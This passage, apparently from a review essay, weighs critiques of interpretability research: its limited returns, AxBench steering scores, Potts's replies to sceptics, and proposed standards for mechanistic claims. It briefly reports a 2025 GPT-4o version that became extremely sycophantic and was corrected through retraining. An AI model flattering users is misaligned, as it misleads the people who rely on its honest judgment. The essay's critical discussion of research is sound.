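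The argument is strongest against short explanations of whole models. An explanation of one behaviour has less computation to summarise. For example, the circuit that closes quotation marks needed only 12 nodes. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because simplified transformers did fail on strings nested more deeply than usual.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed, including saliency maps, the BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset, and sparse autoencoders. They describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent". The list fairly records explanations that people believed too soon, but researchers discovered these failures by testing the explanations, which is itself some return. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which studies and manipulates patterns across many neurons without tracing circuits. On AxBench, a method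 from the original representation engineering work scored 0.127 for steering, below the sparse autoencoder's 0.165. Simple differences between average activations did better than both, so the benchmark doesn't count against the whole approach. But it gives no reason to think that working at a higher level avoids the problem of weak baselines.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics who think large networks can't be understood that people designed and built them, and that biologists keep studying harder systems. In reply to those who see no practical benefit, he cites several examples, including improvements in model design that followed from the discovery of induction heads. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the field's record look better than it would if he counted only work on circuits.

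On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such testing is no longer enough. A commenter on DeepMind's post worried that demanding results within ten years would discourage such investment, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful.

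Lee and colleagues argue that explanations could serve as part of testing if they met three scientific standards. A claim about a mechanism would have to be falsifiable, hold up when others repeat the analysis, and predict failures that nobody has seen yet. In their ratings of four families of methods, none clearly meets all three standards, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

The main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that makes the model use this form might respond to doctors or to men, and both descriptions would fit the data equally well. An engineer may want to change the neuron if it responds to doctors, because the model is then choosing a gender by profession, but changing it could damage correct translations if it responds to men.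 A benchmark made from the same kind of text would give both descriptions the same score, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them.
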